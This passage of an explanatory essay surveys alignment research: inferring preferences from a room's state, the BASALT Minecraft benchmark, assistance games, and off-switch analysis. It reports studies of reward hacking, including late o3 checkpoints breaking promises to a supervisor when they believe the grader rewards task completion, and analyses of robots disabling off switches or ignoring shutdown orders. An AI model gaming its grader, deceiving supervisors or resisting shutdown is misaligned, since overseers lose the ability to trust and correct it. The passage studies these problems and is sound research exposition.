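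The calculation is a version of inverse reinforcement learning that uses only the final state of the room, not the behavior that led to it. For each possible reward function, the system calculates how likely the present state would be if a person with that reward function had been living there. Suppose someone who didn't care about the vase would have a 5 percent chance of breaking it each day. After one day, an intact vase is very weak evidence that the person cares about it. After 60 days, the chance that an uncaring person would have left it intact is under 5 percent, so its survival favors the theory that the person cares by roughly 20 to 1. A robot told only to cross the room can therefore infer that it should walk around the vase.

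The system has to know how the world works to reconstruct the past. The first version considered every possible past, which is practical only in tiny simulated worlds. A 2021 successor, *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, by David Lindner, Shah, Abbeel and Dragan, trained neural networks to work backwards from the present state. In simulations of moving robots, the new system could reproduce a skill from a single snapshot of a robot performing it.

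Years later, a critic on LessWrong took the blog post about the vase project as typical of alignment work before 2020. The post had used a cleaning robot that breaks things as an example of the problem and explicitly set aside failures in unfamiliar conditions. The critic wrote that if someone soon builds a robot that cleans well, breaks nothing and lets people switch it off, people should admit that a substantial part of what they had called the alignment problem is solved. The critic expected many of them to say instead that this had never been the hard part.

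One reader replied with a comment from the time, which had warned that methods for housecleaning robots might stop helping at some point on the way to superintelligence. Shah conceded that even after giving up the search for a correct utility function, he had probably kept worrying until about mid-2019 that small errors in a system's values would be disastrous. He had continued some projects with that motivation, partly because he likes to finish what he starts and partly because he had a thesis to write. He also advised against reading too much into papers and posts for a machine learning audience, since reviewers at the time could reject a paper for mentioning advanced AI.

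The critic was right about the vase, since language models have learned from text that people don't like broken vases, without anyone having to infer it from the state of a room. But this does not settle whether a system that knows what people want will act on it.

### Language models and Minecraft

OpenAI applied the reward modeling loop to GPT-2 in 2019 and, in 2020, to larger language models that summarized text. People compared two pieces of writing instead of two clips. Users of later models can type what they want in ordinary sentences, as Shah had hoped in 2018. But training still uses the reward function he disliked to determine which answers the model learns to give.

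By the time of the TalkRL interview, Shah regarded language models as a possible source of better reward functions. The host asked how anyone could train a system on something as hard to define as irony. Shah answered that he couldn't write a program to recognize a waterfall from pixels either, but that machine learning had made this possible. He said a larger language model might well learn a concept of irony, which a reward function could then use.

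He also thought that social media companies could someday train their recommendation systems on human judgments of what is good for users. The obstacle was computing costs. He guessed that ranking a post took about a million arithmetic operations, while GPT-3 needed several hundred billion to process one word, so processing a whole post could take ten million times as much computation. But he expected costs to fall, and thought regulators would find it easier to demand a change if they could point to a working alternative.

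Researchers had no good way to compare methods for learning from people. In 2020, an Alignment Newsletter issue covered a contest to find a diamond in the video game Minecraft, and Shah was excited to see any real benchmark for learning from human demonstrations. No team found a diamond. The second-placed team used only imitation and scored 42.41 points, while the best team that used only reinforcement learning came eighth with 8.25. But the goal of finding a diamond is easy to write down, so the contest did not test whether a system could learn what someone wanted.

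Shah and colleagues designed the BASALT competition to test this and announced it in AN #155, in 2021. According to *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, they chose four tasks for which they expected a reward function to be hard to write, such as building a waterfall and taking a scenic picture of it. Contestants could train their systems any way they liked, except by extracting hidden information from the game. Human judges watched two systems at a time and said which did better, and a rating method called TrueSkill turned these verdicts into scores.

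The designers chose Minecraft because players can do many things in it. In the Atari game Pong, a player can hit the ball or lose the point, so a system hardly needs to learn what the goal is. Automatic scores can also be misleading. In Hopper, a standard test with a simulated one-legged robot, a policy that has learned only to stand still gets 1,000 points.

A reader in the discussion of *BASALT* objected that contestants could still write reward functions and rules by hand, since they knew the tasks in advance. The reader thought it would be more interesting if the system had to learn an unknown task from demonstrations or a description. The results gave this objection some support. The winning team, Kairos, broke the tasks into parts and built special components for them, using more than 80,000 labeled images according to the TalkRL host. The runner-up, Obsidian, used a new and more general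 method for learning from demonstrations. Shah pointed out that even Kairos had relied on imitation for moving around, and that Obsidian came quite close. He was glad that the contest had shown how much hand-built knowledge still helped.

Researchers later released about 14,000 recordings of people doing the BASALT tasks and more than 3,000 human comparisons of players and systems, so that others could test new methods against old ones. OpenAI also trained a model on videos of people playing Minecraft, an approach that AN #155 had suggested. Shah commented under the issue that the results made him even keener on Minecraft for testing alignment methods.

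### What systems learn from being graded

A policy trained on a grader's scores could learn to do what its designers want, or it could learn to predict what the grader will reward and do that. The two policies behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the designers want, so observers can't tell them apart by watching. The example of the commuter on the slow road raised the same problem, except that here a person is trying to infer a machine's goal.

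In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) gave two copies of a language model different beliefs by training them on invented articles and textbooks. In the first copy's documents, graders reward one way of writing code and OpenAI's leadership prefers another. The second copy's documents swap the two styles. If the model's coding style follows the grader in both cases, its behavior depends on what it believes the grader rewards. The researchers measured this by taking how often the first copy used a given style and subtracting how often the second copy did.

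They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run without safety training. On average, later versions sided with the grader more. The companion paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), gives figures for an honesty test in which the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool but cannot finish its task without it.

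| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version broke its promise about as often before reading any documents as when it believed the grader rewarded finishing. It became honest when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. An evaluator who saw only the 9 percent would think it fairly trustworthy.

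These models were unfinished, and the graders in the documents automatically rewarded task completion rather than being reward models trained on human preferences, so the result doesn't show that RLHF has the same effect. It still makes Shah's old complaint about reward functions more serious, because a designer can inspect the reward function and still not know what the policy has learned from it.

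Shah, who by then led artificial general intelligence (AGI) safety work at Google DeepMind, had described a similar expectation in an 80,000 Hours interview that Wiblin recorded in December 2025 and published in 2026. He thought it plausible, maybe even likely, that training would accidentally teach models to deceive people. But he expected developers to train on tasks lasting a week or a month at most, so by default a model would cheat for a high score within that time. A plan to take over the world needs much longer-term goals. He granted that short-term deception might grow into something more ambitious, and said no argument ruled it out.

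He also took little comfort from how helpful current models are. He had first worried about systems whose arguments people would struggle to follow. He thought that problem hadn't arrived yet, so success with today's models is weak evidence about it.

He also described a DeepMind method for preventing some cheating that nobody can detect. Suppose a model has to write tests for a program and then the program itself. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward for a program that passes also reinforces the steps before it, so the model can learn to write easy tests. In DeepMind's method, an overseer judges the tests by how useful they look for the work ahead, and the model gets no credit for them if the program later passes. The model then gains nothing by writing easy tests, even if the overseer would never have noticed the trick. The method resembles Christiano's earlier proposal for approval-directed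 agents, which choose whatever action their overseer would approve of most. Shah had summarized that proposal in AN #34.

It also has the same drawback. A chess program that plays only moves its overseer approves of will probably lose to a grandmaster, and Shah accepted that the DeepMind method would sometimes reject a brilliant idea because it looks just like a cheat. The model can reduce this problem by explaining its plan, but the overseer now has to judge how each step will affect the final result, which is much of the credit assignment that Leike and colleagues had hoped to spare people.

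## Helping a person while uncertain what they want

Reward modeling trains a policy to maximize a reward model's score. In an *assistance game*, the machine tries to maximize the person's own reward function without knowing what that function is. The person's actions are evidence about that function, so the machine has a reason to watch, ask questions and accept corrections.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defined such a game under the name in their title, usually shortened to CIRL. It has two players, a human and a robot, and these parts:

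- the possible states of the world, the actions open to each player, and the probabilities with which those actions lead from one state to the next
- a parameter θ, which stands for what the human wants and which only the human can see
- a reward function R(state, human's action, robot's action; θ), which gives both players the same reward
- a probability distribution over starting states and values of θ, which both players know
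- a discount factor γ, which makes later rewards count for less.

On every turn, both players see the state, act, and see what the other did. An optimal pair of policies has the highest expected total of discounted rewards. The robot updates its beliefs about θ as it watches the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and the robot's beliefs, so the robot doesn't need to remember anything else.

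IRL usually assumes that the person acts as if no robot were there. But a robot learns little from watching someone make coffee as efficiently as possible. If the person wanted the robot's help tomorrow, they would slow down and point out where the spare coffee is, and the robot might ask what a button does or try making a cup itself. In an assistance game, both players gain when the robot learns, so teaching and asking questions can be good strategies without anyone programming them in.

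One of the paper's examples shows how much a person can gain by teaching the robot. Suppose a person values a staple at 0.51 and a paperclip at 0.49. The person makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1, so a person working alone would make two staples. But a robot that sees the person make two staples will conclude that staples are probably much more valuable, and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50, so the person loses 0.02 on their own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's.

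### Russell's three principles

In late 2019, Shah devoted a bonus issue, AN #69, to Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible* and some of the papers behind it. Russell argued that AI research had been building machines to pursue fixed objectives, and that this becomes dangerous when someone gets the objective wrong. Almost any fixed objective gives a machine a reason to avoid being switched off, since it can't achieve anything once it is off. He proposed three principles instead:

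1. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as far as possible.
2. At first, it is uncertain what those preferences are.
3. Human behavior is the ultimate source of information about them.

CIRL formalizes these principles for one person and one robot. The two share a reward function (the first principle), its parameter θ is hidden from the robot (the second), and the robot updates its beliefs about θ (the third).

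Writing a reward function is also human behavior, so under the third principle it counts as evidence. Shah summarized *Inverse Reward Design*, a paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues in which a designer trains a robot to collect gold in a world of dirt and grass. The robot later encounters lava, which its reward function doesn't penalize. The designer had never needed to think about lava, so the missing penalty is little evidence that lava is safe, and a cautious robot avoids lava. Shah liked the paper and said it had probably influenced his own project on the vase. He added that the same robot would avoid a pot of gold if it had never seen one in training.

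Shah had made a related argument in his post *Reward uncertainty*, which he summarized in *Alignment Newsletter* #42. If a system keeps a single best estimate of the reward and revises it after feedback, the feedback is a threat by the standards of its current estimate, because it may change what the system pursues. If the system instead assigns probabilities to many reward functions and plans for what it may learn, feedback helps it get more reward, so it has no incentive to disable the part that learns from people. An attempt to switch it off would be strong evidence that it was doing something very bad. Shah thought the system might still prevent the shutdown, but would at least stop doing the bad thing.

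### The off switch

The off-switch game makes this more precise. Suppose the robot clearing the dinner table could also pack up the half-finished jigsaw. There is a 70 percent chance that the owner has lost interest and would like the space, in which case packing it up is worth +10, and a 30 percent chance that the owner would be upset, in which case it is worth −20. The robot can bypass the owner and pack up the jigsaw immediately, perhaps by disabling its off switch. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can announce its plan and wait for the owner to either allow it or switch the robot off.

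*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) compares these options in general. In this example, acting immediately is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. If the owner always chooses correctly, the robot continues only when the result is good, so waiting is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7. If the owner chooses wrongly 20 percent of the time, waiting is worth 0.7 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.3 × 0.2 × 20 = 4.4.

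| Robot's belief that packing up is worth +10 | Owner's error rate | Act | Shut down | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0% | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| 70% | 20% | 1 | 0 | 4.4 |
| 95% | 20% | 8.5 | 0 | 7.4 |
| 100% | 20% | 10 | 0 | 8 |

The robot waits for its owner's decision because that decision gives it information it lacks. If the owner errs 20 percent of the time, waiting is the best option when the robot puts the chance of a good result from acting between about 33 and 89 percent. The robot acts without permission if the chance is higher and switches itself off if it is lower. Waiting would have no advantage if the switch were triggered at random.

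Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also derived a formula for a robot whose belief about the value of acting follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

advantage of waiting = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × P(correction)

Here π′ measures how much more likely the person becomes to allow the action as the action's value rises, E[π′] is the average of π′, and P(correction) is the chance that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The robot's deference therefore depends on how uncertain it is and how closely the person's choices follow the action's value. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give its passenger an off switch, because the car knows roughly what to do and the toddler doesn't.

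Designers can't solve the problem just by making the robot very uncertain. Such a robot would be easy to stop but would often propose the wrong action, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

### Objections and replies

Shah thought the game ended too soon, because in reality a robot that avoids being switched off can go on learning. Suppose it could block its off switch, leave the jigsaw alone, and watch until it knew for certain whether the owner still wanted the jigsaw. That plan would be worth 7, while waiting for an owner who errs 20 percent of the time is worth only 4.4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had acknowledged in their conclusion that other sources of information could give a robot an incentive to avoid being switched off. Shah was not very worried, because the robot would do nothing until it had found out how to be useful. He expected really bad outcomes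 only if it became confident in the wrong reward function.

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, showed how that could happen. In one of his games, a risky action is worth 2 or −50 with equal probability, and a safe one is always worth 1. There is a 10 percent chance that the programmers have made a sign error that makes the system value the bad outcome at +54 instead of −50. A system with the error takes the risky action and ignores any order to shut down, since both of the risky action's outcomes look better than the safe action. The error therefore leads to a loss of 50 in 5 percent of all games, or 2.5 per game on average. No human strategy can make up for that, because the best possible outcome is only 2.

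If the programmers hard-code obedience to the shutdown order, the person can average 0.9. But when Carey let the faulty system avoid the places where the button worked, the problem came back. He argued that a shutdown button is for cases where everything else has failed, so it shouldn't depend on the system having correct beliefs about reward.

Later theoretical results also depend on strong assumptions. *Human Control* (2023) gives conditions under which a CIRL agent shuts down when it should. Among other things, the person must never request an unnecessary shutdown, and the agent must know what the person has observed. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) contains a negative result for agents that simply maximize expected reward under their beliefs. That result rests partly on the assumption that the reward function gives positive scores to states people consider catastrophic,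 so this is another case of a wrong reward function.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection, the problem of *fully updated deference*, concerns a system that has learned all it can about the reward. It may still be uncertain, but no further observation would help, so it maximizes the average reward over the remaining possibilities. It then behaves like a system with a fixed objective and may disable its off switch. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favorite color. The AI is uncertain about the color, but all of its hypotheses include paperclips.

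In AN #69, Shah replied that both objections matter only if the system's beliefs are wrong. A system that has correctly learned everything it can should already have learned that people want to be happy and don't want to be killed, so maximizing the average should go well. The objections would be decisive only if it were impossible to give the system even a reasonable starting set of beliefs about reward, which Shah considered "quite a strong claim".

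Russell answered that a system should never assign zero probability to any hypothesis. It could begin with simple reward functions and consider more complex ones when the simple ones explain people's behavior poorly. Shah thought this could work in principle but might take too much computation, and he found it unclear how it would handle preferences that change over time. He also noted that the error might lie in the model of the human instead of the starting beliefs. This is the more serious gap in Russell's answer, because giving every hypothesis some probability would not establish why the commuter takes the slow road.

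Shah had wider disagreements with the book. Russell expected powerful AI to need several conceptual breakthroughs, while Shah thought learning alone might be enough. If so, researchers would also have to deal with *inner alignment*, the problem that a trained system may pursue a different goal from the one its training rewarded. Rewarding the right goal would not solve this. Shah also thought people might be able to correct mistakes in the human model as they appeared, since an uncertain system would accept being shut down, but he was not sure this would be enough.

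Russell and Shah also disagreed about a world with many people and many machines. Russell worried that an assistant could help its owner in ways that were legal but antisocial, such as making someone else even later for a meeting because its owner was running late. Shah thought that if everyone had such an assistant, the usual ways people punish rudeness might still work.

### What an assistant can do that a separate learner cannot

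In *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), Shah and colleagues argued for assistants over systems that first learn a reward function and then act on it. In their kitchen example, a robot has to bake a pie for someone who is too busy to answer questions. It doesn't know whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry, but every pie needs the same dough. An assistant makes the dough now and asks about the filling when she is free. A system that must finish learning before it acts has to guess the filling or leave the dough until later.

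In another version, she wants apple pie, but some of the apples may have worms, and the robot doesn't know whether to put wormy apples in the trash or the compost. An assistant asks only if it finds worms. A system that must finish learning before it acts has to ask beforehand, even though the answer probably won't matter. Such a system is a special case of an assistant, so the best assistant can never do worse. But finding the best assistant may take far more computation.

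The kitchen example assumes that the person knows which pie she wants. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies people who are still finding out what they like. For example, a person might try four ways of arranging a desk, each with its own unknown chance of a good day's work. Each morning the person asks for an arrangement, and the robot can provide that one or a different one. Only the person finds out how well the day went.

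Chan and colleagues simulated 50 rounds with several learning strategies. They trained one robot with the correct model of how the person learns, and another to assume that the person already knows the best option and makes only occasional random mistakes. The table shows the change in total reward compared with no help, where each success is worth 1.

| How the simulated person chooses | Robot with the correct model | Robot that assumes the person already knows |
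|---|---|---|
| Usually the best option so far, sometimes a random one | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Repeats a success, switches after a failure | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Each option as often as it seems likely to be best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favors options that look good or are still uncertain | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Close to the best possible strategy | −0.71 | −1.50 |

A person who repeats a choice after a success and switches after a failure is a mediocre learner alone but easy to help, because each request shows whether the last round went well. With the right robot, this person fell short of always choosing the best option by an average of 3.5, close to the 3.2 for the best unassisted strategy. Someone who learns better but reveals less may be harder to help. However, these strategies were simple and simulated, and a robot in someone's home would not know which one its owner was using.

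### Deployment and training

In June 2021, Filan interviewed Hadfield-Menell about assistance games. Hadfield-Menell described them as a tool for analyzing how people communicate goals to AI systems, and asked whether the choice of a language model's training data conveys enough about what people want. In his opinion on the interview, Shah said he liked the question and called assistance games a good way to think about how a large neural network should behave once people are using it. He was less sure what they implied for training, during which a person would see only a small part of what the system does.

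He gave a related reason for not working on assistance games himself. Deep learning searches for a program that scores well in training, and the intelligence is in the program it finds. The safety argument applies only if that program is uncertain about what people want and treats their behavior as evidence of it. Training in an assistance game may encourage this but does not guarantee it.

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) showed that such training can at least produce a useful assistant. The assistant helps a person build a house in Minecraft without seeing the blueprint. More than 10^400 blueprints are possible, compared with fewer than 20 goals in earlier studies. The person and the assistant both gain 1 point for each block correctly placed or removed and lose 1 for each mistake.

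An assistant trained with ordinary reinforcement learning learned to build almost nothing, because most of its early guesses were wrong and lost points. Rewarding it only for its own blocks helped slightly, but Laidlaw and colleagues warned that this could give the assistant a reason to stop the person from building. AssistanceZero instead predicts the blueprint and the person's next actions, and uses both to plan.

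AssistanceZero also needed a realistic human model to train with. Real people completed 80 percent of a house in ten minutes. A simulated person trained only to maximize reward completed 99 percent, and one trained only to imitate people completed 41 percent. One that combined imitation with planning came closest to real people, at 75 percent. With AssistanceZero's help, this simulated person needed 179 building actions instead of 245. An assistant trained to imitate a human helper saved only about four actions.

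Real participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for an expert human. They were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. For example, if it had built a wall too high and the person removed a block or two, it removed the other extra blocks. Laidlaw and colleagues did not compare it with an assistant trained by the full RLHF process, so the study doesn't show that assistance games beat the usual method for language models.

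They suggested applying the approach to language models by having one model play a user with a hidden task and another judge whether the assistant completed it. Training would then include a stand-in for the person, which partly answers Shah's doubt. But in Minecraft the training program could check every block against the blueprint, and most of what people want has no blueprint. The experiments with o3 also suggest that a policy may learn to do whatever its grader scores highly, and here the grader would be a language model.

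### Assistants that hide things, and assistants that don't guess

Even an assistant with exactly the right goal may have reasons to hide information. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) studied games in which neither player sees everything in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*. In one example, a person asks for a list of software versions to install, and only the assistant knows which ones will work on the machine. If the assistant can't send a message, its best move is to remove the incompatible versions from the list so that the person makes a better choice.

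An assistant may also hide information to learn what someone prefers, or to make a decision easier. Suppose a person must choose between two settings. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. A long manual gives the exact values, while a short summary shows only which setting is better. If the person makes more mistakes when less seems to be at stake, as in the Bradley-Terry rule, they get an average of about 3.93 with the summary and about 3.86 with the manual.

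Emmons and colleagues proved that an assistant able to send unlimited messages never needs to hide things to pass on what it knows. If the person can also send messages freely, the assistant doesn't need to hide things to learn their preferences either. Real messages take time and people misunderstand them, so both incentives to hide things could remain in practice. A person who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate probabilities about the world, but users of real systems rarely know the policy.

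*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) describes an assistant that tries to increase a person's *empowerment* instead of guessing what they want. Empowerment measures how strongly the person's current action affects what happens later. Moving an obstacle out of someone's way increases it because they can then reach more places. The method outperformed earlier empowerment methods on synthetic benchmarks and worked in a version of the cooperative cooking game Overcooked.

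A mathematical guarantee links empowerment to the person's average reward, but it assumes that people's possible goals are spread evenly over everything that could happen, which real goals are not. Bob, the smoker who wishes he weren't addicted, might want an assistant to keep cigarettes out of his reach, but an assistant that only preserves his options has no reason to do that.
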